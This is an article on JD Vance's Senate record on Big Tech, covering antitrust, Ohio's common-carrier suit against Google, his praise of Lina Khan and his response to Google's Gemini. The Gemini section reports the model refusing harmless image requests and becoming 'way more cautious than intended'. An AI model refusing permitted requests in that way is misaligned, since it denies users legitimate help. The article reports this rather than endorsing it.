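# JD Vance in the Senate on Big Tech, Antitrust and Google's Gemini, 2023–2024

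## Vance's record on technology companies before 2024

JD Vance, a Republican, represented Ohio in the US Senate from January 2023 until January 2025, when he resigned to become Vice President under Donald Trump. Most of his Republican colleagues opposed the Biden administration's antitrust policy, but Vance praised its best-known enforcer, Lina Khan. He also called for a breakup of Google, pressed the company over the political slant he saw in its AI model Gemini, and argued that regulating AI would protect the firms that were already dominant. He criticized Big Tech, the usual name for the largest American technology companies: Google (owned by Alphabet), Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft.

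Before entering the Senate, Vance worked in the technology industry as a venture capitalist, buying shares in young companies. He had also written a bestselling memoir, *Hillbilly Elegy*. In 2020 he started a fund in Ohio, Narya Capital, with money from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, according to TechTarget's *J.D. Vance is a Silicon Valley insider and tech policy critic*. Roll Call's *Once a tech investor, Vance is now Big Tech critic* lists Thiel as a co-founder of the fund. Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, then funded much of Vance's Senate run, Axios reported. He gave $10 million to a political committee supporting Vance in March 2021, months before Vance announced his candidacy.

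Vance and Thiel also invested in Rumble, a video site popular with conservatives that bills itself as a competitor to Google's YouTube. Vance therefore had a financial interest in a rival of the company he attacked most often, and Rumble would have benefited from any rule that made Google treat other firms' videos as favorably as its own. That is a reason to examine his arguments closely, but it does not refute them, since a company's smaller rivals are often the first to notice how it treats them.

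### Antitrust, common carriage and Section 230

Two federal bodies enforce antitrust law, the law against monopolies and anticompetitive mergers: the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Khan chaired under Biden. They divide the large companies between them. The DOJ sued Google in October 2020 over search and again in January 2023 over advertising technology. The FTC sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020, and Amazon in September 2023. Khan therefore did not run the cases against Google, the company whose power Vance most wanted to reduce. Some press accounts confuse the agencies' roles; Roll Call's profile of Vance, for example, wrongly attributes a suit against Google to Khan's FTC. The 2020 suits against Google and Facebook were filed during Trump's first term, before Biden's appointees took office.

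Since about 1980, American courts have mostly used the consumer welfare standard, judging business conduct by its effect on consumers, mainly through price, output and quality. Its defenders like it because judges can test it against evidence and it does not punish a company merely for being big. Critics, including Khan, think it misses too much. A search engine that charges its users nothing will rarely raise a price, and quality, which the standard does cover, is much harder to measure. The standard gives little weight to harm to workers, suppliers or small rivals unless it eventually affects consumers. It hardly accounts for political influence over what people read, the harm Vance talked about most.

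Vance has at different times favored breaking up Google and regulating it as a common carrier. A court that finds an antitrust violation can order a company to sell or separate parts of its business. AT&T shed its local telephone companies in 1984 to settle a DOJ suit. Common carriage leaves the company whole but requires it to serve all comers without discrimination, as a railroad or telephone company must. The choice between them depends on whether one thinks competition can return, because common carriage accepts the company's dominance and imposes duties on it.

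Section 230, a provision of a 1996 telecommunications law, protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post and over their own decisions to take posts down. Before Congress passed it, court decisions left platforms to choose between moderating nothing and being liable for everything their users posted, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2026). Roll Call describes Vance as in favor of curtailing Section 230, while TechTarget reports that he endorsed repeal. Either change could worsen his complaint that platforms remove too much, because a company that can be sued over its users' posts has a strong reason to remove more of them. Full repeal has not gained much support in the Senate. Senators at a Commerce Committee hearing in March 2026 seemed skeptical of it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026).

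### The Ohio suit against Google

Vance took up the issue of common carriage while he was still a candidate. On June 8, 2021, Ohio's Republican attorney general, Dave Yost, sued Google in a county court, asking it to declare the company a common carrier, or a public utility, under Ohio law. Yost's complaint was commercial, alleging that Google gave its own products prominent and enhanced places in search results and denied competitors the same treatment, a practice known as self-preferencing.

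That September Vance filed an amicus brief, an argument from someone who is not a party to the case, with the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, and DJ Swearingen, a Republican state legislator. Vance's campaign announced that he had signed on to the lawsuit, a slight overstatement. Vance wrote of fighting "Google's control of the public square" in a post that appears in The Star News Network's *U.S. Senate Candidate Vance Signs onto Ohio Big Tech Lawsuit* (2021). He emphasized speech, whereas Yost had complained about clicks and competitors.

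MediaPost's *'Hillbilly Elegy' Author Urges Court To Declare Google A Common Carrier* reports that Vance and his co-signers compared Google to telegraphs, telephones and paging systems, which Ohio courts had already treated as common carriers. They wrote that Google is likewise "in the business of carrying and transmitting messages", offers its services to everyone, and plays an essential part in economic and political life. Google had claimed a First Amendment right to arrange its results as it saw fit. Vance and his co-signers answered that common carriers have little First Amendment protection against a duty to give access.

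The brief's weakest point was its claim that Google transmits messages. As evidence, it cited Google's content delivery networks, which large web companies use to speed up video and other heavy traffic. But Yost was suing over the ranking of search results, which is a separate service. Google made a broader objection in its motion to dismiss, arguing that Ohio might as well ask a court to declare Fox News or Walmart a public utility because most people in some town prefer it.

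Elizabeth Banker of Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by the tech industry, called the brief "a half-baked legal strategy" and cited a 2019 Supreme Court decision that the private operator of a cable channel is not bound by the First Amendment. That precedent is less decisive than she suggested, because it settled only that the Constitution does not itself forbid a private company from censoring. The Ohio court faced a separate question, whether a state may impose a duty of equal access.

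Vance's side did better at first than its critics expected. In May 2022 the judge dismissed the public utility claim but let the common carrier claim proceed, a decision Yost's office celebrated in *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (Ohio Attorney General, 2022). *Sen. Vance Backs Suit To Declare Google Common Carrier* (Bublé, 2024) reported that Vance, by then a senator, and an anti-monopoly nonprofit backed the state again in March 2024. In August 2025 the trial court ruled for Google without a trial. According to a summary by Google's law firm, Jones Day (2025), the court held that Google Search does not transport persons or property for hire and does not provide its results indifferently.

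Yost appealed two weeks later and issued a statement about "fairness in the digital marketplace" (Ohio Attorney General, *AG Yost Appeals Ruling in Google Common Carrier Case*, 2025). He had allies on the left as well as the right. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, filed a brief that traced three centuries of common carriage and urged the appeals court to treat search as a common carrier, like railroads, telegraphs and telephones (Open Markets Institute, *Amicus Brief Urges Ohio Court of Appeals to Uphold State's Authority*, 2025).

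Three appeals judges ruled for Google on June 8, 2026, exactly five years after Ohio sued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026) reprints long extracts from the opinion, including the court's response to the telephone analogy. A search has two parts. In the first, the user sends a query to Google, and the judges were willing to assume that Google might have a duty to pass it along fairly. In the second, Google consults its own index, ranks and filters the results, and assembles a new page. "Traditional common carriers do not create the cargo they transport," the court wrote. Ohio's complaint concerned only the second part.

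The other half of the test, serving the public indifferently, failed for a more practical reason. Judges who oversee a common carrier consider whether its rates are fair. Google charges searchers nothing, so a judge would have to supervise the order of the results instead, which looked to the court like regulating speech. The court added that Google's size might justify legislation but did not entitle judges to extend the old doctrine.

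The law professor Eric Goldman pointed out in *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)* that Andrew King, who wrote the opinion, once worked for Yost and has campaigned for the state's Supreme Court as a pro-Trump conservative. Partisan hostility therefore cannot explain the result. The ruling also drew indirectly on a 2012 paper, commissioned by Google, that defended the company's First Amendment right to choose its search results. A federal court later cited that paper in a case about the Chinese search engine Baidu, and the Ohio judges relied on the Baidu case.

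Goldman, a longtime opponent of the suit, doubts that Ohio will spend more on it now that Yost has left office. He also thinks the court's invitation to legislators means little, because the judges warned in the same opinion that imposing common carriage would trigger First Amendment scrutiny. That seems right for a law that dictates the order of results. The court left more room for narrow transparency laws.

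Bloomberg Law's *Ohio's Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026) reported that during the oral argument in April 2026, King wondered whether a win for Ohio would open chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to the same regulation. On the reasoning he later adopted, a chatbot is an even weaker candidate for that regulation than a search engine, because it composes its answer, while a search page at least points to things other people wrote.

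### In the Senate, 2023

Vance joined the Senate Commerce Committee and its subcommittee on communications, media and broadband. He was not on the Judiciary Committee, which handles antitrust law, so much of his work on Big Tech in his first year consisted of letters, hearing remarks and support for other senators' bills.

At a Commerce hearing in 2023, Vance returned to the telephone comparison. He said the idea of someone having their "telephone service turned off for having the wrong political views" 40 or 50 years ago seemed preposterous, but that people now regularly lost access to modern forms of communication for that reason. Roll Call, which reported the remark, connects it to social media companies' removal of posts about COVID-19 vaccines and elections.

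The comparison with a telephone company fits some services better than others. Losing an entire account is fairly similar to losing a phone line, and losing one's email perhaps is too. The Ohio judges said Gmail looks more like a common carrier than search does, though they noted that a federal appeals court had doubted even that. The comparison is weaker for the removal of a single post, because social networks constantly decide which posts to show to strangers, a choice telephone companies never had to make about calls. Texas and Florida passed laws to limit such decisions. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts, and its majority opinion treated curating a feed as protected expression.

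Vance also took up trade policy in May 2023, when he wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai to object that tech companies were trying to "enshrine favorable policy in international agreements". The Biden administration was then negotiating digital rules at the World Trade Organization and in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a set of talks among 14 countries. The first Trump administration had proposed the WTO version in 2019. According to Roll Call, the rules would have required governments to let companies move users' data freely across borders. Governments could not have required firms to store data domestically or submit source code for official review. Vance feared that companies would move Americans' data abroad and escape laws that Congress had not yet written.

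Supporters of the rules considered them much more ordinary. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in *The Administration Should Disregard Progressives' Unfair Attacks on Its Digital Trade Agenda* (2023) that the administration was only extending the old trade principle of non-discrimination to digital commerce, in line with existing US law. On this view, foreign governments would weaken American firms to protect their own if there were no such terms. The two sides were partly addressing different problems, since ITIF was worried about foreign regulators and Vance was at least as worried about constraining American ones.

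Democrats had raised much the same objection before Vance did. In April, Elizabeth Warren and six colleagues, including Ohio's Democratic senator, Sherrod Brown, wrote to the same two officials and warned that the rules could obstruct AI regulation, among other things, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office's *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Reiterate Concern over Big Tech Pushing Digital Trade Rules* (2023). The Biden administration withdrew its support for the rules at the WTO in late October and suspended key parts of the Indo-Pacific talks in November, according to Democratic lawmakers in The Star's *US suspends Indo-Pacific talks on digital trade* (2023). Pressure from Biden's own party probably influenced him more than Vance's letter did.

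In 2023 Vance objected to trade policy that sheltered American technology companies from regulation. That position has not been government policy during his vice presidency. In August 2025 Trump threatened "additional tariffs" on countries with digital taxes or regulations, which he portrayed as designed to harm American technology companies. CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* treats this threat as part of a broader use of trade pressure against foreign digital rules.

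Vance mostly joined other senators' technology bills. He co-sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, a bipartisan bill that would require platforms to design their services to prevent or reduce harms to children, such as sexual exploitation and bullying. The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024, in a package with a children's privacy bill, but the full House never voted on it before that Congress ended. Vance blamed the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, for the Senate's slowness on technology, and told Axios that good bills left the Commerce Committee but never got a vote.

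He did not support every bill aimed at a large platform. When the Senate debated whether to force the sale of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, he told Axios he was wary of giving the government so much power over an individual company. He had shown no such worry about Ohio's suit, which named only Google. In March 2024, he and the Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse introduced a bill to end tax-free treatment for the largest corporate mergers. It applied to any company above a certain size, so it did not single out one company, but it did not become law.

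## Support for Lina Khan and tougher antitrust enforcement

In August 2023, six months before his praise of Khan made headlines, Vance supported her plan to lengthen the form that companies file before merging. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the FTC and the DOJ of a large merger in advance and then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. The requirement applies to mergers above a threshold that changes every year. The threshold was $111.4 million in 2023, according to Kraus and Chambliss in the National Law Review.

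In June 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department proposed to redesign the form that companies file before large mergers, in the FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2023). Kraus and Chambliss found that the proposal made many significant additions to the form and very few deletions. Companies would have to explain why they wanted the deal, describe where their businesses competed, and disclose subsidies from foreign governments such as China's.

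Vance and Jim Banks, then a Republican representative from Indiana, wrote to welcome the changes. Citing national security, they asked the agencies to prioritize sharing information about mergers involving Chinese companies, according to The Capitol Forum's *Vance's Letter to FTC on HSR Form Review Suggests Interest in All-of-Government* (2024). Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats supported the form for a more general reason. In a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023), they argued that officials needed more information to judge mergers in the short time the law allows. The Capitol Forum took Vance's letter as a sign that he wanted the whole government to work on competition, which seems a lot to infer from a request about China. The letter does show that he was willing to require more paperwork from merging companies, which business groups opposed.

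### RemedyFest

Vance explained his views more fully on February 27, 2024, at RemedyFest, an antitrust conference in Washington named for remedies such as breakups. Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, organized it with Bloomberg's venture capital fund. About a hundred people came, and Khan and Warren also spoke.

Vance told the audience that many Republicans thought Khan was engaged in "some sort of fundamental evil thing". He considered her one of the few people in the Biden administration "doing a pretty good job". He particularly liked her "broader understanding of how we think about competition in the marketplace", according to The Hill's *Vance*. He thought antitrust policy should promote innovation and consumer choice and not be "so obsessed on pricing power" that it ignores "all the other things that really matter".

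He was vague about what those other things were, but The Verge's *J.D. Vance is anti-Big Tech, pro-crypto*, written by a reporter who attended, suggests two. One was the chance for new companies to enter a market. Vance argued that challengers to Meta would need blockchain technology to verify their users' identities, so overregulating it would protect incumbents. The other was political influence. He said Google and Facebook had "really distorted our political process", and he worried that Google could sway voters by how it arranged search results about Joe Biden's competence.

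Vance's complaint about price applied more to how enforcers had often worked than to the consumer welfare standard. A merger that doesn't change prices can still fail that standard if it eliminates a promising product.

Vance and Khan largely agreed on concentration and startups. While in law school, Khan became known for a paper that used Amazon to argue that American antitrust policy was broken. She has compared corporate power to monarchy, according to Legal Dive, arguing that Americans who rejected a king would not want unchecked businesses running their economic lives. Vance also appealed to history at RemedyFest, saying that the early supporters of antitrust law saw that "concentrated private power could be just as dangerous as concentrated public power". He wanted the political right to recover that insight.

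Vance and Biden's antitrust enforcers differed over political speech. The enforcers concentrated on advertising markets and consumer prices, while Vance wanted to reduce the companies' control over what people read. He said friends on the left shared his worry about Google and Facebook but might disagree "directionally" about the solution. He feared that some of his allies on competition policy were "a little too pro-censorship". This was a serious problem for the alliance, because the two sides could support the same lawsuit but want different outcomes. An order that opened Google's advertising system to rivals would address much of what the enforcers objected to but leave the search results unchanged.

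### The "Khanservatives" and the 2024 campaign

The few Republicans who admired Khan became known as "Khanservatives", a nickname that appeared in a Wall Street Journal headline. The Capitol Forum applied it to Vance, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, Representative Matt Gaetz of Florida and former Representative Ken Buck of Colorado.

Khan's Republican supporters did not all admire her equally. Gaetz praised her work against data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, and hoped it would continue under Trump. Hawley liked her "renewed vigor" on antitrust but called her leadership a "mixed bag", according to NOTUS's *The Biden Official With MAGA Admirers*. Matt Stoller, an anti-monopoly campaigner who once worked with Khan, told NOTUS that many conservatives see monopolies as "government-like institutions". Legal Dive gave another reason for their support, that many had turned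 against large companies over diversity and environmental programs. Most of the party's leading voices on antitrust remained hostile to Khan, including Senator Ted Cruz, who called her "extreme and radical".

Vance's support for Khan became more important in July 2024, when Trump chose him as his running mate. Four days later, the Wall Street Journal's editorial page complained that Vance had "embraced Biden's most lawless regulator". But Vance was closer to Trump on Big Tech than that complaint suggests. A Reuters report carried in MacDailyNews' *President Trump's VP pick J.D. Vance supports Big Tech crackdown* (2024) noted that the first Trump administration had begun the investigations of Meta, Amazon, Apple and Google. Vance had said at RemedyFest that he had not discussed antitrust with Trump but thought Trump's instincts were "quite good".

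During the campaign Vance qualified his praise. In an August interview he said he did not agree with Khan on everything. The same month, after a campaign event in Kenosha, Wisconsin, he told a reporter that she was "justifiably worried" about Big Tech's concentrated power. But he thought she was sometimes too aggressive with smaller companies, which made it harder for businesses to raise money. "She's not perfect," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Vance praises Biden-appointed FTC Chairwoman Khan for avoiding 'ridiculous woke stuff'*. He also liked that she did her job and did not act as "a ridiculous diversity enforcer".

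This endorsement was narrower than the one Vance gave at RemedyFest in February, when he praised Khan's way of thinking about competition. In August he mostly praised her choice of targets, and his compliment about diversity had nothing to do with antitrust.

### The case against Khan

Critics complained mainly that Khan ran the FTC badly, that her approach gave companies no clear rule, and that it discouraged investment in startups.

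The criticism of Khan's management rested largely on a report by the House Judiciary Committee, which drew on subpoenaed documents and interviews with FTC staff. According to RealClearMarkets' *JD Vance Seeks Big Increase in Govt's Economic Footprint*, the committee found that Khan regularly ignored the advice of her professional staff. Critics also cited falling morale in surveys of federal employees. The report was hardly neutral, since the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, openly opposed Khan and told NOTUS that she had "been terrible". RealClearMarkets also suggested that she may have ignored the staff because they favored the consumer welfare standard. If so, the dispute was partly about policy, and a new chair who wants to change an agency's direction usually meets resistance from people who preferred the old direction. But Hawley, who supported Khan, also complained of "a lot of infighting",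 so the criticism of her management probably had some substance.

Critics also pointed to Khan's losses in court. Judges refused to block Microsoft's purchase of the game maker Activision Blizzard and Meta's purchase of Within, a virtual reality fitness company. Gaetz replied that "sometimes you gotta lose a few of these cases to make good law". That is a reasonable defense of some losses, but the same argument could be used to excuse almost any number of them.

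Ilya Shapiro of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *What to make of the Trump-Vance approach to the FTC* that Khan had yet to win an antitrust case in court. In fact, a federal judge had blocked a merger of two healthcare advertising businesses at the FTC's request in December 2023. Shapiro also blamed the FTC for stopping JetBlue from buying Spirit Airlines, but the DOJ had brought that case. He was right to worry about Spirit's survival, and the airline filed for bankruptcy in November 2024.

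The complaint about unclear rules is harder to dismiss. Under the consumer welfare standard, a company can at least ask whether a merger will hurt its customers. RealClearMarkets argued that a broader test that weighs the interests of everyone a company affects gives enforcers no clear guidance and lets them challenge any merger they dislike.

Khan's defenders could point to the merger guidelines that the FTC and the DOJ issued in December 2023, which include a numerical test. Officials square each company's percentage share of a market and add the results. They presume a merger harms competition if it raises this total by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. In a market of five equal companies, the total is 2,000 and a merger of any two adds 800, so lawyers could warn those companies in advance. Other parts, such as the concern about industries trending toward consolidation, are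 much less precise. But Trump's FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson, kept the guidelines in February 2025, which suggests they were workable.

Quillian (2023), a lawyer at Covington, found that Khan's FTC and the DOJ took fewer merger enforcement actions in fiscal 2023, and challenged a smaller share of reported deals, than the agencies had in any of the previous 19 years. Those figures don't show how many mergers companies abandoned or never proposed. Khan boasted of deals that companies had dropped, so a low count is compatible with strong deterrence.

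Vance's version of antitrust is even less clear than Khan's. Regulators can estimate market shares, but they have no comparable way to measure how much control over political information is too much. A company trying to obey a limit on that control would have to guess what the officials in power thought of its politics.

Morgan Reed made the argument about investment at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on July 11, 2024. He was president of the App Association, a trade group for small software companies that gets much of its money from Apple. When Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked whether the FTC's merger policy was discouraging new AI services, Reed called the proposed merger form "terrible". He said investors in startups expect nine out of ten to fail and need the possibility of one huge success. If the FTC was "capping at $119 million anybody's success level", investors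 would put their money elsewhere, he said, according to the committee's official record of the hearing, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025).

Reed's figure was roughly that year's threshold for reporting a merger, and companies above it already had to file. The FTC's proposal would have made them provide more information, but it would not have stopped anyone from selling a startup for $500 million. A startup that sold for less than the threshold would not normally have to file, which also weakens Reed's complaint that the FTC had ignored the effect on small businesses.

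A longer form costs money and can delay a sale, but the fear of a challenge probably matters much more, because investors who expect officials to fight the sale will pay less for a startup in the first place. Reed made this broader and better argument in his written testimony, where he objected to the FTC's study of partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies. He later told the committee that AI developers need enormous sums to train models, and that cloud computing companies have both the money and the expertise to help them.

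Supporters of the form could reply, as Warren and her colleagues had, that officials cannot find the harmful deals in a month without better information. Reed gave Budd no estimate of how much investment the form would deter. Startup investors were also divided. Y Combinator's business depends on successful startups, yet it hosted a conference full of people who wanted to restrain the companies most likely to buy them. Founders who hope to sell to Google need different things from antitrust law than founders who hope to compete with it.

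A few minutes later, Vance questioned Reed about AI regulation and did not mention the form he had welcomed 11 months earlier. Vance's comment in August about capital formation was close to Reed's position. The FTC adopted a shorter version of the new form in October 2024, and its Republican members voted in favor.

### Gail Slater at the Justice Department

Khan left the FTC soon after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Chairs usually leave when the presidency changes party, so her departure is weak evidence about how much influence Vance had. Trump promoted Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, to replace her, and in March he fired the two Democratic commissioners.

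Several of Vance's former aides took jobs with influence over antitrust policy. Axios' *Vance allies set to flex antitrust muscle against Big Tech* (2025) named Gail Slater, who became head of the DOJ's antitrust division, and James Braid, who ran the White House office that deals with Congress. According to the Department of Justice's *Abigail Slater*, she spent ten years as an FTC antitrust lawyer and worked in Trump's first White House before advising Vance on economic policy in the Senate. The Senate confirmed her in March 2025.

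In her first major speech, Slater made a conservative case for strict enforcement, which she called "America First" antitrust. The law firm Proskauer said her approach continued the recent aggressive policy but framed it in conservative terms, with the division taking on "Goliaths" to protect consumers, workers and smaller businesses. Vance had asked for something fairly similar at RemedyFest.

Slater had trouble putting tougher antitrust enforcement into practice. In January 2025, before her confirmation, the DOJ had sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks, a rival maker of networking equipment, for $14 billion. Government lawyers argued that the deal would leave two companies controlling 70% of the market. The department settled in June and let the purchase proceed. The next month, its leaders fired two of Slater's deputies.

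Slater announced her own departure on February 12, 2026. The administration had pushed her out after she lost a series of disputes with senior officials who wanted lighter regulation, according to Semafor's *US government's antitrust chief ousted* (2026). The latest was over settlement talks with Live Nation, the concert and ticketing company that the DOJ was suing to break up. Investors seemed to think her exit made a settlement more likely. Live Nation's shares rose as much as 5.8% on the news, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster* reported.

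Raskin and Nadler (2026), two senior House Democrats, wrote to Attorney General Pam Bondi that nobody principled remained to protect the Antitrust Division from "this cascade of corruption". They were political opponents, but the division did go without a Senate-confirmed head for months. According to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*, Stanley Woodward, a senior DOJ official, took direct control of it in June 2026 without a formal announcement. Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead it, a law professor who had told Legal Dive in 2024 that a Trump FTC would be "far more favorable to business" than Khan's. Democrats challenged his independence at his confirmation hearing. Slater joined the law firm White & Case. She had discussed returning to private practice, where she would advise companies on getting mergers past what *Trump antitrust chief Gail Slater plans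 a comeback* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026) called "an unpredictable administration".

Slater worked for Vance in the Senate, and in the administration's first week he said that "Big Tech does have too much power". But the DOJ and the White House decided on the settlements and dismissals, and Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute had made the general point to The Verge in July 2024 that "VPs don't set policy, presidents do." Slater's past work for Vance is not enough reason to credit him with her policies or blame him for her removal.

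### The Google and Meta cases

The Trump administration continued the large technology cases it inherited and asked for breakups of both Google and Meta. Judges have refused every time.

In the search case, a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make it their default search engine. In September 2025 the same judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He restricted exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some data with rivals, but let the payments continue. Both sides appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and bar Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported. Google wants the court to overturn the finding, arguing that it won by competing on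 the merits. The two sides asked for oral arguments as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

The second Google case concerned the software that places ads on websites. A judge in Virginia found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized parts of that business, but in September 2026 she refused to break it up. She instead ordered changes in conduct that limit Google's ability to favor itself over rival advertising companies, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. The DOJ praised the order and did not rule out appealing her refusal.

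These rulings complicate Vance's criticism of the law. The government proved two monopoly cases against Google under existing legal standards, even though the company's search engine is free to users. Prices still mattered because advertisers pay them. The government had a harder time persuading a judge that a breakup was the right remedy.

The FTC did worse against Meta. It had sued over the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and Khan's staff rewrote the complaint in 2021 after a judge dismissed the first version. Ferguson's FTC took the case to trial in 2025 and lost that November. The two sides mainly dispute which apps compete with Meta's. The FTC says Meta monopolizes "personal social networking services", apps for keeping up with friends and family. Meta says its users now mostly watch other things, so it competes with TikTok and YouTube. According to MediaPost's *Meta Fights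 FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's. In October 2026 the FTC was still asking that court to revive the case.

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* put the agencies' record in seeking Big Tech breakups at no wins and three losses. The DOJ's suit against Apple and the FTC's suit against Amazon have yet to go to trial. The Amazon case will better test Khan's ideas, since she became known for writing about the company and brought the case herself.

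## The response to Google's Gemini

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to Gemini, its AI chatbot. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of a female pope, black Vikings and Founding Fathers of several races. When Fox News Digital asked for a picture of a white person, Gemini refused on the grounds that the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes". *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reported that Elon Musk and other critics called the company "woke". On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

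Google apologized the next day. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that Google had built the feature on a separate image model, Imagen 2, and adjusted it to avoid known problems such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. Because Gemini had users all over the world, the company also wanted a request for football players, or for someone walking a dog, to produce a range of people.

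That is a sensible default when a request leaves people's ethnicity open. A request for a picture of the Founding Fathers doesn't mention race either, but they were white, and Google's tuning made no exception for people whose race is known. Raghavan also said that over time the model became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

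Raghavan explained the error but did not say who had chosen the tuning or whether anyone had tried historical prompts before the launch, which would have quickly exposed the problem. His account partly supports the critics. Google made a deliberate choice about values when it tuned Gemini to show a range of people, though the historical errors seem to have been accidental.

Users also complained about Gemini's written answers. When prompted, it did not state whether Musk's memes or Adolf Hitler had done more harm to society, or confirm that Hamas was a designated terrorist group. On February 27, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that the model's responses were "completely unacceptable".

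### The post, the interview and the letter

Vance wrote that "it's time to break Google up" on February 23, the day of Google's apology. He was replying to a post on X which claimed that Google News increasingly cited left-leaning sources, not reacting to Gemini, according to an article from The Verge that TechYes republished. The Verge (2024) later described the claim as "Google is rigging the election", which may be someone's interpretation of the same Google News figures. Vance called Google "an explicitly progressive technology company" with monopolistic control of information, and said this mattered more than any other issue of election integrity.

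The figures came from AllSides, a company that rates the political leanings of news outlets. It reviewed 937 Google News stories from two weeks in the autumn of 2023. About 63% came from outlets it rated as left or left-leaning, up from 61% in 2022, according to AllSides' *Google News moved further left in 2023, compared to previous year* (2024). The New York Post put the share from outlets on the right at 6%. A Google spokesperson called the method "flawed" but gave no details, as AllSides noted in its roundup of the coverage.

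A rise of two points is small, and the count lacks a baseline. If left-leaning outlets publish more of the widely read reporting, an impartial selection would favor them too. The Economist had earlier tried to supply a baseline with a statistical model that predicted how often each outlet should appear, partly from ratings of its trustworthiness. *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics* found that center-left papers got the most links, but about as many as the model predicted. Far-right sites and the far-left Daily Kos got few. The magazine conceded that its model would be partisan if the fact-checkers and prize juries behind its ratings were. According to Phillips, a Substack writer, AllSides' audits from the second half of 2025 put the left-rated share at 73%. That increase is harder to dismiss, though the newer figure still has no baseline.

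Vance cited Gemini when he again called for breaking up Google in a Fox News interview with Maria Bartiromo on Sunday, March 3. He described Google as "one of the most dangerous companies in the world", according to Fox Business' *Ohio senator demands Google 'breakup' amid Gemini debacle*, and accused it of forcing left-wing bias on the country. He asked viewers to think of undecided voters searching for Donald Trump and Joe Biden just before voting, and said, "We saw this with the release of Gemini." The day before, House Judiciary Committee chairman Jim Jordan had written to Alphabet to ask whether the Biden administration had influenced Gemini.

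Vance's argument is weakest where it moves from Gemini to Search. Raghavan had written that the Gemini app was separate from Search, and although Google had an obvious interest in saying so, the two products do work differently. Gemini's embarrassing failure was a good reason to examine Search, but poor evidence of what an examination would find. Vance could reasonably have argued that the same executives oversaw both products, and that a company in which nobody stopped the Gemini launch might have missed similar problems elsewhere.

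The third statement was a letter to Pichai on June 3, 2024, which Vance signed with two other Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming and Mike Lee of Utah. It was much milder than the interview. The senators praised Google's research, thanked the company for acting quickly on the images, and wrote that Gemini "may be misrepresenting reality in certain contexts" (Senator Lummis's office, 2024). The accompanying press release, *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (Senator Lummis's office, 2024), went further and accused Gemini of intentionally disregarding historical facts. It quoted Lummis and Lee but not Vance.

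The senators' best questions were about testing. They asked, separately for images and text, whether Google had known about the problems before release, and either why it had released the product anyway or why its checks had failed. They also asked Google to explain in simple terms the decisions behind the "diverse" Founding Fathers, to describe how its training would change, and to commit to putting factual accuracy ahead of ideological viewpoints. They complained that Google had made no public statement about Gemini's written answers, which Pichai had criticized only in an internal memo.

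Other questions had less to do with political slant. The senators asked whether Google trained its models on users' conversations, how it kept personal information out of the training data, and how its data deals with social networks such as Reddit affected what the models learned. They also asked whether Google was paying publishers to run articles written with unreleased AI tools and, if so, whether readers knew. Finally, they asked what a simple and useful disclosure of a model's abilities and limits would look like.

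The senators did not mention a breakup or antitrust law in the letter. They asked for information and better engineering, which Google could have provided at its existing size. They set no deadline, and Google had no legal duty to answer. It is unclear whether Google replied.

The senators expected Google's systems to represent "observable, irrefutable and objective facts". That standard covers the race of the Founding Fathers and the legal status of Hamas, but not the comparison of Musk with Hitler, which is a moral judgment, even if an easy one. It also helps little with abortion, taxes or gun control, where people who agree on the facts still disagree about what to do.

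Vance still supported breaking up Big Tech companies in October 2024. When the comedian Tim Dillon asked him on a podcast how to prevent censorship by Big Tech, he answered, "I think you have to break these companies up," because they had become too big and too powerful, according to MLex's *Google needs to be broken up for being 'too big,' 'too powerful'* (2024).

### Breakups, slant and the First Amendment

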